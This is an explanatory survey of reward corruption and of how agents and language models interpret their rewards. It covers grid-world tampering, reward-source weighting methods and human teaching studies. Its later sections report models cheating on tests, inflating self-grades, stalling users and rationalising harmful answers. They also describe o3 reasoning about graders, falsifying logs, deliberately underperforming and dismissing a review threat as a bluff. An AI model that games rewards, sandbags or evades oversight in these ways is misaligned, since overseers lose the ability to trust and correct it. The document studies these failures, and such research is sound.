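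The guarantee doesn't cover the program's input. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and the program counts the diamonds in that view. The agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its lens. The program is unchanged and still scores its input correctly, but the input is false. The sheet of paper in front of the camera works the same way, so this design does nothing to discourage the test.

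An agent that navigates with the same camera the reward program uses has some reason to keep the view clear. If the reward program has its own camera, the agent lacks even that reason.

One remedy is to let the reward program see everything the agent has observed and done. It could then give reward only for the right sequence of actions, such as one step up, one step right, then stop. So a safe reward program exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, but a designer who knew the sequence could program the agent to follow it directly.

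A more practical remedy, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs instead of its camera image. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its lens still believes there is no diamond in the goal area, so it gets no reward. The agent must also plan as if the way it forms beliefs will never change. Otherwise it might alter its beliefs to get the reward.

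The reward program then has to interpret those beliefs correctly. One version of the agent might store "90% sure of the first possibility" as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so the same reward program would encourage opposite behaviour in the two. For the box and the camera, designers would have to find the part of the agent's beliefs that represents the number on the box and distinguish it from the part that represents the number in the image. They would be choosing the distal reading themselves, and the agent would need enough clear views of the box to form accurate beliefs about that number.

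## Simulations and human teachers: agents that weigh several reward sources

Designers can give an agent several sources of reward and let it learn how much to trust each one, so that they don't have to settle every question about the reward in advance. Researchers have tried this with small simulated agents, because in a simulation they know the true reward and can measure how much of it the agent collects. Some of these agents do overrule false signals, but all of them start with some information about which signals to trust. What an agent's success proves depends on where that information came from.

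### Choosing at random in a small grid

Everitt and colleagues illustrated their 2017 theory of corrupt reward with a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1.

They compared three kinds of agent, running each 100 times for a million steps. The Q-learning agent learned the value of each action by trial and error and took the one with the highest value, except for an occasional random move. The softmax Q-learning agent also favoured high-value actions but chose others more often. The quantilising agent picked a tile at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8.

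| Goal tiles | True reward per step, Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilising agent, across the three thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.11 | 0.67 to 0.77 |

The Q-learning agent found the corrupt tile and stayed there, so it observed a high reward of about 0.92 per step throughout.

Only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile exceed any of the three thresholds. Choosing among them with equal probability would give averages of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.72 with one, two and four goal tiles. The observed averages were close to these values with two and four goal tiles. With one goal tile, the averages for the two higher thresholds were far below 0.45, which this calculation doesn't explain.

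Softmax also chooses at random, but among actions instead of tiles. Suppose one door leads to a good room and 99 doors lead to a corrupt one. An agent that picks doors at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt room, while an agent that picks rooms at random gets the good one half the time. Everitt and colleagues thought the second method might help in the boat race, where circling the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning. An agent willing to give up that 20% could choose from a large range of winning routes.

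With one goal tile, only half of the attractive tiles were genuine, and the quantilising agent had no way to find this out.

### Why multiplying the evidence fails

An agent must also decide what to infer when two reward sources contradict each other. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may say this to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. An algorithm that learns from her words assigns a high probability to her preferring toast, while one that learns from her choices assigns a high probability to cake. At least one of them has a wrong observation model, meaning a wrong assumption about how her words or choices reflect what she wants.

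The standard Bayesian method multiplies the probabilities that each hypothesis gives to the two pieces of evidence. An invented example with a third dish shows what can go wrong:

| What Alice wants | Support from her words | Support from her choices | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.99 | 0.00001 | 0.0000099 | 8% |
| Cake | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.0000099 | 8% |
| Pasta | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 83% |

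The robot concludes that Alice probably wants pasta, which neither source suggested. Each source assigns a near-zero probability to the other's top option, so multiplying the probabilities favours pasta, which is merely unlikely under both. This conclusion is correct if both observation models are right, but if one is wrong, it is an arbitrary result of how small the probabilities happened to be.

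Multiplication can also hide the conflict altogether. Suppose each source reports a number for how much Alice likes cake, and the robot assumes that each report has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the reports are 0 and 10, the robot estimates the value as 5, give or take about 0.7. It would be exactly as sure if the reports were 4.9 and 5.1, although a sensible person would be much less sure after seeing 0 and 10.

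Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted the robot to retreat to a wider range of beliefs when its sources disagree. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), extends the idea of treating a written reward as evidence about the designer's intentions. It works with two reward functions, one from each source:

1. It draws a random share $b$ between 0 and 1.
2. It simulates a batch of behaviour in which a share $b$ comes from an agent following the first reward, and the rest from an agent following the second.
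3. It finds the single reward function that best explains the whole batch.

Repeating these steps many times produces a spread of reward functions. Following any of them leads to a mixture of the behaviours that the two original rewards would produce. If following the first reward would be worth 10 to Alice and following the second would be worth 2, following any reward in the spread is worth between 2 and 10. The robot therefore never does worse than it would by following the worse of the two original rewards, but it can still do harm if both lead to harmful behaviour.

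A variant called MIRD-IF assumes that either source could be wrong about each feature separately, so it also considers rewards that take the value of cake from one source and the value of toast from the other.

### One jar of flour

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested seven ways of combining rewards in a simulated kitchen, where a robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. None of these steps can be undone. When planning, the robot penalizes any action that would make it less able to pursue a reward it still considers possible, so it should stop when the next step depends on something it doesn't know.

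In one test, the first source gave 3 points to cake and none to toast, the second gave 3 to toast and none to cake, and both gave 1 to pasta. MIRD made dough and stopped. Following either source alone would have led to cake or toast, so MIRD did not keep pasta possible. MIRD-IF did not use the flour, because each source might be wrong about the dish it scored highest, and if both were, pasta would be the best choice. Which robot behaved better depends on how the sources tend to fail, and the kitchen environment provides no evidence about that.

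In another test, the two sources agreed. One was a written reward for cake. The other came from Shah and colleagues' method of learning from the state of the world, which treated a cake already in the kitchen as evidence that somebody liked cake. With six of the seven methods, the robot baked another cake. The seventh, which assumes random errors, estimated the value of cake at about 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71. That leaves a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake, so the robot didn't bake.

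A third test made one source louder, giving 1 point to toast and between 0.01 and 0.7 to cake. Simply adding the two rewards always led to toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were best at keeping both options open, though they sometimes did nothing at all. (Each result comes from five runs.)

Designers using MIRD have to specify the rules of the environment and the list of features, and decide to trust both sources equally. MIRD has no step for identifying which source is faulty, so that uncertainty remains until somebody resolves it.

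### Whom to ask

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also describe an assistant booking a flight for Alice. The options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. Alice's words imply that an hour of her time is worth $9, while her past bookings imply about 11 cents. Each flight is the best choice for some value in between, so the assistant should ask her before booking. The researchers did not test this kind of questioning.

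If several people could answer, the assistant also has to choose a teacher. Suppose Alice answers a yes-or-no question about her preferences correctly 95% of the time and a colleague does so 70% of the time. A standard measure of how much an answer is worth is the average amount by which it moves the log odds towards the truth, which for a teacher with accuracy $p$ is

$$(2p-1)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

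This gives 2.65 for Alice and 0.34 for the colleague. One answer from Alice is worth about eight from the colleague, so the assistant should ask her unless her time is more than eight times as valuable. Even this ratio overstates the value of the colleague's answers, because the formula assumes that errors in different answers are independent, and someone who has misunderstood what Alice wants will repeat the same mistake.

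The assistant also needs to know the 95% and 70% figures, which it may not be able to learn by watching people choose. In Hosseini and colleagues' model, someone who picks the same option 95% of the time might be judging a small difference in reward carefully or a large one carelessly.

Asking two teachers the same question makes their trust values easier to compare, because the difference in reward between the options is the same for both. If one teacher picks an option 95% of the time and the other picks it 70% of the time, the first has a trust value about 3.5 times as high. But if they tend to pick opposite options, the assistant can't tell from their answers which teacher favors the worse one. To find out, it needs a question whose answer it already knows.

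### Overruling a majority

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent rewarded by a group of evaluators. Some are honest, while others flatter the agent, reward laziness or deliberately mislead it. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that if the group's average favours the wrong action, an agent that learns to maximise that average loses true reward at a constant rate forever, and more feedback only makes it settle on the wrong action more firmly.

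Their remedy, Epistemic Source Alignment (ESA), gives the agent a few "axioms", which are facts or safety rules that it can check for itself. The agent starts by trusting all evaluators equally. On a random 10% of steps it compares each evaluator's rating $y_m$ with the axiom's value $z$, and updates that evaluator's weight:

$$w_m\leftarrow w_m\,e^{-\eta\,|y_m-z|}.$$

It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and learns from the weighted average of the ratings. The number $\eta$ controls how heavily it penalizes a disagreement.

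The first test was a grid of 100 squares with a goal worth 20, four squares of lava worth −50 and a square of candy worth −0.1. Eighty per cent of the evaluators rated the candy at 10 and the lava at only −1. Before any check, the average rating for candy was 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 7.98, and an ordinary agent went for the candy. An agent that used the median rating did the same. The median is a common defence against a few extreme raters, but here the extreme raters were the majority.

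The axiom in this test was that lava is worth −50, so a dishonest evaluator who rates it at −1 is wrong by 49. With $\eta=0.5$, a single check multiplies that evaluator's weight by $e^{-24.5}$, which is about 1 in 44 billion. From then on the agent relies only on the honest 20% of evaluators, who also rate the candy truthfully.

The axiom didn't cover candy, so the agent learned something its designers hadn't told it, but it did so by assuming that people who are wrong about lava are also wrong about candy. If the same majority had rated the lava correctly and lied only about the candy, every evaluator would have passed the check and the agent would have kept going for the candy. Ghasemi and Crowley exclude this case by assuming that honest evaluators agree with the axioms better, on average, than dishonest ones. The agent also has to enter the lava to learn anything from it. If it checks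 one step in ten, it has to enter about ten times on average. That is acceptable in a simulation but would be a poor way to learn whom to trust about real hazards.

When the assumption holds, trust shifts quickly. If dishonest evaluators are wrong by at least $\gamma$ more than honest ones, then after $t$ checks the dishonest group's total weight is at most

$$\frac{\text{number of dishonest evaluators}}{\text{number of honest evaluators}}\;e^{-\eta\gamma t}.$$

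With eight dishonest evaluators, two honest ones, $\eta=0.5$ and $\gamma=1$, twelve checks bring this below 1%.

Liars could try to keep their ratings close to the axioms. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that if a check has a typical error of $\sigma$, an evaluator whose ratings are off by more than $2\sigma$ loses influence. They conclude that liars must become nearly honest to keep their influence. That is right when $\sigma$ is small compared with the differences in value between options, but a majority that distorts its ratings by less than $2\sigma$ could still reverse the order of two options that are close in value. The proof also assumes that the axiom gives an unbiased estimate of the true reward, which is a much stronger requirement than having a rule about lava.

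### How much the axioms contained

The second test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as possible. Eight of ten evaluators penalised any movement. The robot learned to stand still with ordinary training, but with ESA it hopped at a speed above 2, about as well as a robot trained on the true reward.

It is unclear how little information the agent needed to identify honest evaluators. Ghasemi and Crowley describe a "progress axiom" that checks whether the robot moves when it makes an effort, but their list of settings defines the internal signal as the true reward itself. If the agent could look up the true reward on a tenth of its steps, the result shows that such lookups can identify honest evaluators, but not that a simple rule of thumb can.

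In the third test, the agent repeatedly chose among ten options for 5,000 steps, using ratings from ten evaluators. One rival method was Dawid–Skene, a standard way to estimate each evaluator's reliability from how well the evaluators agree with one another. It did very well when 20% of evaluators were biased but collapsed at 60%, because it then trusted the biased majority. ESA worked in both cases. With 80% biased, it earned an average of about 2.13, compared with 0.94 for an agent that imitated the majority. ESA's performance declined when Ghasemi and Crowley added noise to the axioms, but it still beat the rival methods. It also worked when bias spread from one evaluator to another through a social network.

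When all the evaluators were biased, ESA did no better than an agent that didn't try to judge them. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 makes this kind of failure unavoidable, because the agent can shift trust between evaluators but can't lower its trust in all of them at once.

Hosseini and colleagues' method depends on an honest majority, while ESA depends on correct axioms. Ghasemi and Crowley call ESA's reliance on fixed, hand-designed axioms its main limitation and want to automate the search for new ones.

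That would be hard to do from the ratings alone. An agent looking for rules that most evaluators agree on would conclude that candy is good and lava is nearly harmless. It could learn from its own experience that lava destroys robots, but it would still need to know that its designers don't want robots destroyed.

### Judging feedback by its effect on learning

In *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to have an agent judge feedback by tracking how its own behaviour changes as it learns, without axioms or any other outside check. The idea is that reliable feedback pushes the agent steadily in one direction, while unreliable feedback pushes it back and forth.

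The method tracks how much the agent's policy shifts between updates, whether it keeps preferring the same action, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates. Every 1,000 steps it sorts recent experiences into a stable and an unstable group. Each experience gets a trust weight equal to its probability of belonging to the stable group, and the agent learns less from experiences with low weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using PPO, a standard training algorithm. In the main test, each reward had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random number. In a second version, this happened only in certain states.

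| Test on HalfCheetah | PPO alone | PPO with trust weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random corruption, average score | 805 | 854 |
| Random corruption, worst run | 383 | 634 |
| Corruption only in certain states, average score | 1,054 | 1,914 |

The first improvement in the average is small compared with the variation between runs, which was more than 100 points. The gain in the worst run is larger, and the gain in the second version is larger still.

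Random numbers are the easiest false rewards to detect this way, because they are inconsistent with one another. A sheet of paper that always shows "1.0" is consistent, and an agent that learned to keep it in front of the camera would quickly settle into that behavior. The mirror-image argument also applies to the agent's own learning, since two worlds with the same observed rewards would change the agent in the same way.

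One experiment seems to contradict this, but its result may have had more to do with the agent's inexperience than with the false rewards. Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of every reward for the first 30% of training, which made the rewards consistently false, and trust was low until the true rewards returned. An agent's behaviour changes a lot early in training anyway, and trust also took time to build up when the rewards were noisy but unbiased.

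Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may learn nothing from its internal signals about a deceiver who adapts to it. Their method depends on the assumption that coherent learning indicates reliable feedback. The designers supplied this assumption, and the agent never tests it.

They also trained an image classifier on wrong labels for its first 6,000 steps and correct ones for the remaining 14,000. It reached about 98% accuracy, but its uncertainty fell during the first phase and never rose again. They interpret this as lasting damage hidden by good performance. The low uncertainty could also be explained by classifiers normally becoming more confident as they train. Showing the damage would require a comparison with a classifier trained only on correct labels.

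Zhang, Su and Li (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, describe a related method with weaker results, in which an agent learns more slowly when its training becomes unstable. They took 23 snapshots of a trained agent, disrupted the training of each by randomly reversing the learning signal, and let it recover with and without the method. The final score was better with the method in 13 cases and worse in 10. If the method made no difference, a result at least this good would occur by chance about a third of the time. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether an agent can detect a false reward source, because it disrupted the learning process and left the reward itself correct.

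### What people mean by a reward

All these agents assume that an honest evaluator's rating measures how good an action is, but psychologists have found that people use rewards differently. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 39 people trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping in the garden. They watched 24 dogs make one move each and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

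Ho and colleagues then added up the responses along a loop that leads up the path, through the garden and back to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, with an average of 1.20 per lap. A dog that only wanted treats should therefore keep repeating the loop, accepting the scoldings in the garden to collect the praise on the path, and never enter the house, where the training ends.

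This was not because people thought dogs can't plan ahead. When asked whether a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises or nothing, 92% said the scoldings and praises. Yet only one of the 39 gave the pattern of feedback that would have suited a dog trying to maximise its reward.

Most people still rewarded the loop overall when they trained the same dog for longer. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog was scripted to improve steadily and then walk the loop on the last day. By then people were giving less praise, but 24 of the 37 still gave the loop a positive total, averaging 0.67.

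The dog in that experiment ignored its trainers. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) reports that other dogs, which ran standard reinforcement learning algorithms, turned back along the path to earn more praise, and that people kept rewarding them. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues) describes a later series of experiments that also included dogs that learned from their trainers. These experiments again found that people had a strong tendency to use rewards as messages.

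The message is roughly "that was the right thing to do". A learner that understands this doesn't add up the praise. It asks which behaviour the teacher probably has in mind. For each candidate policy $\pi^*$, it calculates

$$P(\pi^*\mid h)\propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*),$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $f_i$ is the teacher's response to action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. Praise on the way to the house makes it more likely that the teacher wants the dog to go there. Going round again for the same praise would gain nothing, since the dog would be doing something it believes to be wrong.

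Marklund and colleagues studied this confusion of value with reward, in which people praise an action for what it is likely to lead to and the algorithm treats the praise as a reward in itself. The error also affects what the learner does after the teacher leaves. Ho and colleagues (2017) give the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. A student who wanted only the praise would stop writing them after graduating, while one who took the praise as information would continue.

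Teachers can prevent the loop by rewarding only the final step, or by punishing each backward move enough to cancel the praise for the forward one. This becomes laborious in a complicated task, where each reward may need several punishments to balance it. People also don't seem to think that punishment works by making an action less rewarding. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* found that they expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a painful one, as long as it conveys the message.

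These results favour an agent that treats reward as evidence, but it still needs the right observation model. In the first experiment, 17 of the 39 people mostly praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 praised any step on the path, even when the dog was walking away from the house. A learner that takes all praise to mean "correct move" would conclude from the second group that both directions are right.

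The learner could find out which kind of teacher it has by walking away from the house once and seeing whether the praise stops. If the praise continues, a learner that considers both kinds of teacher can infer that this one is only telling it to stay on the path. A learner that maximises praise would discover from the same test that it can earn praise forever by walking back and forth.

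## Language models: experiments and episodes from real training

A language model in ordinary training can't find out what its trainer means the way a dog can, by walking away from the house and noticing whether the praise stops. The model writes an answer, software scores it, and an algorithm uses the score to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The model normally never sees the score, and it starts the next task with no memory of the last one.

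### Where the reward comes from

Developers first train a network to predict text, then usually to imitate good answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. For conversation, the reward often comes from a reward model, a separate network that learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which is about a small model that learns from its users, notes that developers commonly collect these preferences offline, before the training that uses them. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic checker that compares an answer with a known solution or runs tests on the code.

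Developers generally freeze the reward model, so its parameters do not change while it scores the language model's answers. A chatbot's reward could then represent at least three goals: good answers, answers that raters would prefer, or answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates every long answer by the same amount, no later score in the training run will reveal the error. New comparisons by people might reveal it, but only if the developers decide to collect them.

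Designers also decide how far to trust each source. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's reward signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. Some of the simulated agents in the previous section adjusted such weights as they learned, but a language model can't because the weights are settings in the training program.

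A model can still find a fault in the reward during training without planning to look for one. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task, and only one passes the tests, by cheating. The update then makes cheating more likely, just as the maze agent's number for "right" rose after it reached the exit. As Turner pointed out, a model can learn to cheat like this without pursuing reward itself.

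After release, a language model's parameters usually stay fixed and it receives no reward. The model is then much like Cohen's agent that stops seeing its reward, except that it acts on whatever tendencies its training gave it, which may or may not include seeking reward. It can still get information about its goal from the conversation. If a user writes "no, I meant the other file", the model can use that correction until the conversation ends.

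### Models that keep learning from their users

Some newer systems keep learning after release. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and trained it on whether users accepted its suggestions. Cursor's *Tab RL* reports that it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor later used a similar method to train Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. According to Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer*, each cycle turns billions of tokens (fragments of text) from real use into reward signals, and a new version comes out every five hours.

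daily.dev's summary of that work, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, lists modest gains. For example, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. But the model also learned to exploit the reward signal. It sometimes issued faulty commands that avoided a negative reward, or asked unnecessary questions to put off editing.

With such a system, information about the goal keeps arriving after release, and the company can correct a mistake in one version's reward when it trains a later one. It still decides which reactions count and by how much. The model also gains more influence over its own reward signal, since what users do next depends partly on what the model has just done. An unnecessary question fits the proximal reading, in which the goal is to avoid a bad score, but it fits equally well with a habit that formed because edits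 sometimes earned bad scores and questions didn't.

*CLaaS* (2026) proposes a service for this kind of learning that would collect a model's interactions through an ordinary chat interface and update its parameters in the background. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gives the model a memory instead of updating its parameters. After each task, the system receives either only a signal of whether the task succeeded or, if it failed, the correct sequence of actions.

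An agent with such a memory comes closer to the theory, because it can read its feedback and compare it with what it saw during the task. It might notice, for example, that a supposedly correct sequence would have refunded the wrong customer. But the experiment used only verified corrections, so it didn't test whether the agent would notice a false one.

### Letting a model grade itself

In most training, a language model can influence its score only through its answer. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave two small models direct control of it. The models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, summarised news articles, classified film reviews as positive or negative, and did single-digit arithmetic. Africa and Ting trained them for 500 rounds under three conditions:

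- The model gave an answer, and an outside measure of its quality was the reward.
- The model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the outside measure was still the reward.
- The model graded its own answer, and that grade was the reward.

Their theory predicts what should happen under the last condition. If one action always brings the maximum reward of 1, and honest work brings at most $r_{\text{task}}$, then the first action is better by at least

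$$1-r_{\text{task}}$$

however short-sighted the agent is. A short horizon could deter an agent from testing the camera, but here there is nothing to lose, because a grade of 1 is always a reward of 1.

On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 when the reward was the model's own grade, while the measured quality of the summaries was about 0.05. With outside rewards, both figures were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average quality. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it wasn't, so much of it occurred without any incentive to inflate. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and close to zero or negative otherwise. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the sums right.

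The figure of 0.55 may exaggerate the models' overconfidence. The outside measure for summaries was ROUGE, which counts how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score low, so a model's grade of 0.7 for it might be reasonable on another scale. Comparing the two self-grading conditions is more informative because the models received the same instructions in both.

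The experiment shows that training will inflate a grade when the grade is the reward. This behaviour fits the proximal reading, but it is not evidence that either model chose that reading over another. In the last condition, the reward contained no information about the quality of the answers, so training could not support the distal reading.

### A false belief that feedback keeps confirming

A model can also go wrong when it is only trying to learn what people approve of. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an assistant that must either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. The user approves of agreement with probability $p_S$ and of corrections with probability $p_H$. The assistant isn't given these probabilities, and its world-model has only one adjustable parameter, $\theta$. It assumes that the user approves of agreement with probability $\theta$ and of corrections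 with probability $1-\theta$.

This assistant treats satisfaction as a matter of agreement. It can believe that the user likes being agreed with or likes being corrected, but not that the user often approves of both. If it agrees a share $\pi$ of the time, the value of $\theta$ that best fits its experience is

$$\theta^*=\pi p_S+(1-\pi)(1-p_H).$$

Suppose the user approves of 60% of agreements and 80% of corrections. An assistant that always agrees estimates $\theta$ at 0.6 and predicts that corrections would win approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing and never makes the corrections that would show the prediction is wrong. An assistant that always corrects estimates $\theta$ at 0.2 and keeps correcting. With these approval rates, an assistant that starts out agreeing more than 75% of the time ends up always agreeing.

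If the user seldom approves of anything, the assistant can't settle down. Whatever it has been doing looks bad, so its model implies that the opposite must be good:

| Approval of agreement | Approval of corrections | What an assistant with an accurate model does | What the assistant with one number does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Corrects | Corrects |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Agrees | Agrees |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Corrects | Sticks with whichever it mostly did at first |
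| 0.3 | 0.4 | Corrects | Keeps switching |

An assistant with an accurate model ends up correcting if corrections get more approval than agreement does. The assistant with the faulty model reliably ends up correcting only if corrections get approval more than half the time and agreement gets it less than half the time. Its observation model is wrong, like that of the tea robot with the polite owner, so more feedback of the same kind doesn't help.

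Xu and colleagues looked for these patterns in six language models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They tested a grid of 100 combinations of the two approval rates. In each run, a model responded 50 times to users who had made factual errors, and could see the results of its last 10 choices. The models' behaviour broadly matched the theory. They reliably corrected the user where the theory predicted they would, varied a lot between runs when both rates were high, and switched choices most often when both were low.

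That doesn't establish that the models hold the false belief. A model that repeated whatever had just won approval, and switched after disapproval, would also persist when both rates were high and keep switching when both were low. The experiment also changed only the model's context, not its parameters, so it is evidence about how models use recent feedback, not about what training does to them. Approval is also the goal throughout, so the assistant has to learn only which action wins approval, not whether approval stands for something else.

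Their other experiment fixed the models' beliefs in advance. An honest action earned 10 points, while an attempt to exploit a security weakness earned 100 if it succeeded and lost 100 if someone detected it. If $p$ is the chance of detection, the exploit earns $100-200p$ points on average, which is less than 10 once $p$ exceeds 0.45. At the start, they instructed a model to believe that detection was very unlikely (at most 10%), very likely (at least 90%) or somewhere between 10% and 60%.

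Models told detection was very unlikely attempted the exploit nearly every time, even when they were almost certain to be caught and could see their recent failures. Models told detection was very likely almost never tried it, even when there was no risk. Models with the wide range of beliefs attempted it less as the risk rose, but often kept trying after the risk passed 45%.

These results illustrate how an agent behaves when evidence can't change its beliefs enough. The overconfident models saw evidence against their beliefs and carried on, while the pessimistic ones rarely acted in ways that would have produced such evidence. Xu and colleagues conclude that designers could make agents safe by engineering their beliefs. But the models may have been following instructions to believe something, which is different from having a learning rule that can't revise the belief.

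### What earlier training leaves behind

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, with a different reward in each. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how the order of the stages affects what an agent pursues afterwards. They used small maze-running agents instead of language models so that they could train hundreds.

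In each maze, an agent earned a point for reaching an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. This reward is consistent with seeking red things, crosses or only red crosses. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each and another 96 on two objects in succession, with 3 million steps per stage. They then tested every agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts per pair.

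The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects they had never seen in training. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would more often go to the object with the higher score. The prediction was correct for about 90% of the pairs they had left out when calculating the scores. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, even for features that no longer brought any reward.

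If both objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent that first learned to reach black crosses and then red crosses could get its reward in the second stage by still looking for crosses, so it had little need to learn about red. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences.

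These agents learned one interpretation of their reward without comparing it with the others. Which one they learned depended on what was easiest to see and what they had learned before. All the interpretations concerned objects in the maze, so the study does not directly test whether an agent would learn to pursue the reward signal itself. Its relevance to language models is also uncertain, because they start with a great deal of knowledge from text.

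In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested how well a language model's earlier training holds up when later rewards contradict it. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution with rules such as being honest, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. This training included documents about the rules, example answers, and rewards from another model that judged whether answers followed the constitution.

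They then trained the model on programming tasks where cheating earned reward. They measured the effect on other tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. On one set, the original gpt-oss-20b cheated 3% of the time before this training and 38% afterwards. The models that had learned the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating. But these models cheated less than the original model on written tasks that didn't resemble programming.

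The training never forced the model to decide which source to trust, because the constitution rewards and the programming rewards applied to different questions. One channel rewarded honesty and the other cheating, but a model could satisfy both by following the constitution when asked about it and cheating on code.

Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded models for answering harmful requests that were disguised in a particular way. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of disguised requests, compared with 60% for the models that knew the constitution. After 120 steps, there was little difference. Rewarding models for following the constitution on other requests limited harmful answers to 65%. But a model whose constitution had no rule against harm was about as slow to change, so the rule doesn't explain the delay.

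The models' reasoning differed more than their behaviour. When the models with a constitution gave a harmful answer, they had argued 92% of the time that their rules didn't apply, for instance because the weapon was small. The original model did so 34% of the time. This looks rather like Armstrong and colleagues' child, who picks the parent with the more convenient answer. But training had made the harmful answers more likely, so the models may have produced arguments to go with answers they would have given anyway.

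### Models that reason about their graders

Cohen and colleagues' argument requires an agent that can generate more than one explanation for its reward. Some language models now do this in writing. Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined snapshots of o3 from the capabilities-only stage of its training in an OpenAI article, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. For example, a model whose scenario is filing a factory report might reason about what a hidden test will check.

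Metagaming became more common during this stage, in both ability tests and behaviour tests. The model considered a wider range of hypotheses about what a task rewarded and searched its environment for a grader more often. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in some tests the reasoning stayed about the same length. On behaviour tests, the share of answers that mentioned a possible test of the model's alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the model hadn't trained on any tasks of that kind.

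Later safety training had mixed effects. In a test where the model could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another, where a high score would count against the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct (deliberately scoring low) from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the improvement on the log test might mean the model had learned to behave well for good reasons, or only that it had stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. They also found metagaming in ordinary use, in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT responses they sampled.

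*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical reply, disputes how Schoen and Nitishinskaya interpret such passages in their transcripts. One of its examples comes from a set of questions about what models know of their own situation. A model that discusses oversight in response to such a question may only be answering the question.

A model's behavior is more informative when its instructions and its reward seem to conflict. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the instructions call for one kind of number, while a note visible to the model suggests that a grader will reward another kind. The late snapshot of o3 followed this hint more often than an early snapshot or the released model did. It sometimes did so even when told in its instructions that this would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning if it used the hint. In some of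 those cases, it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

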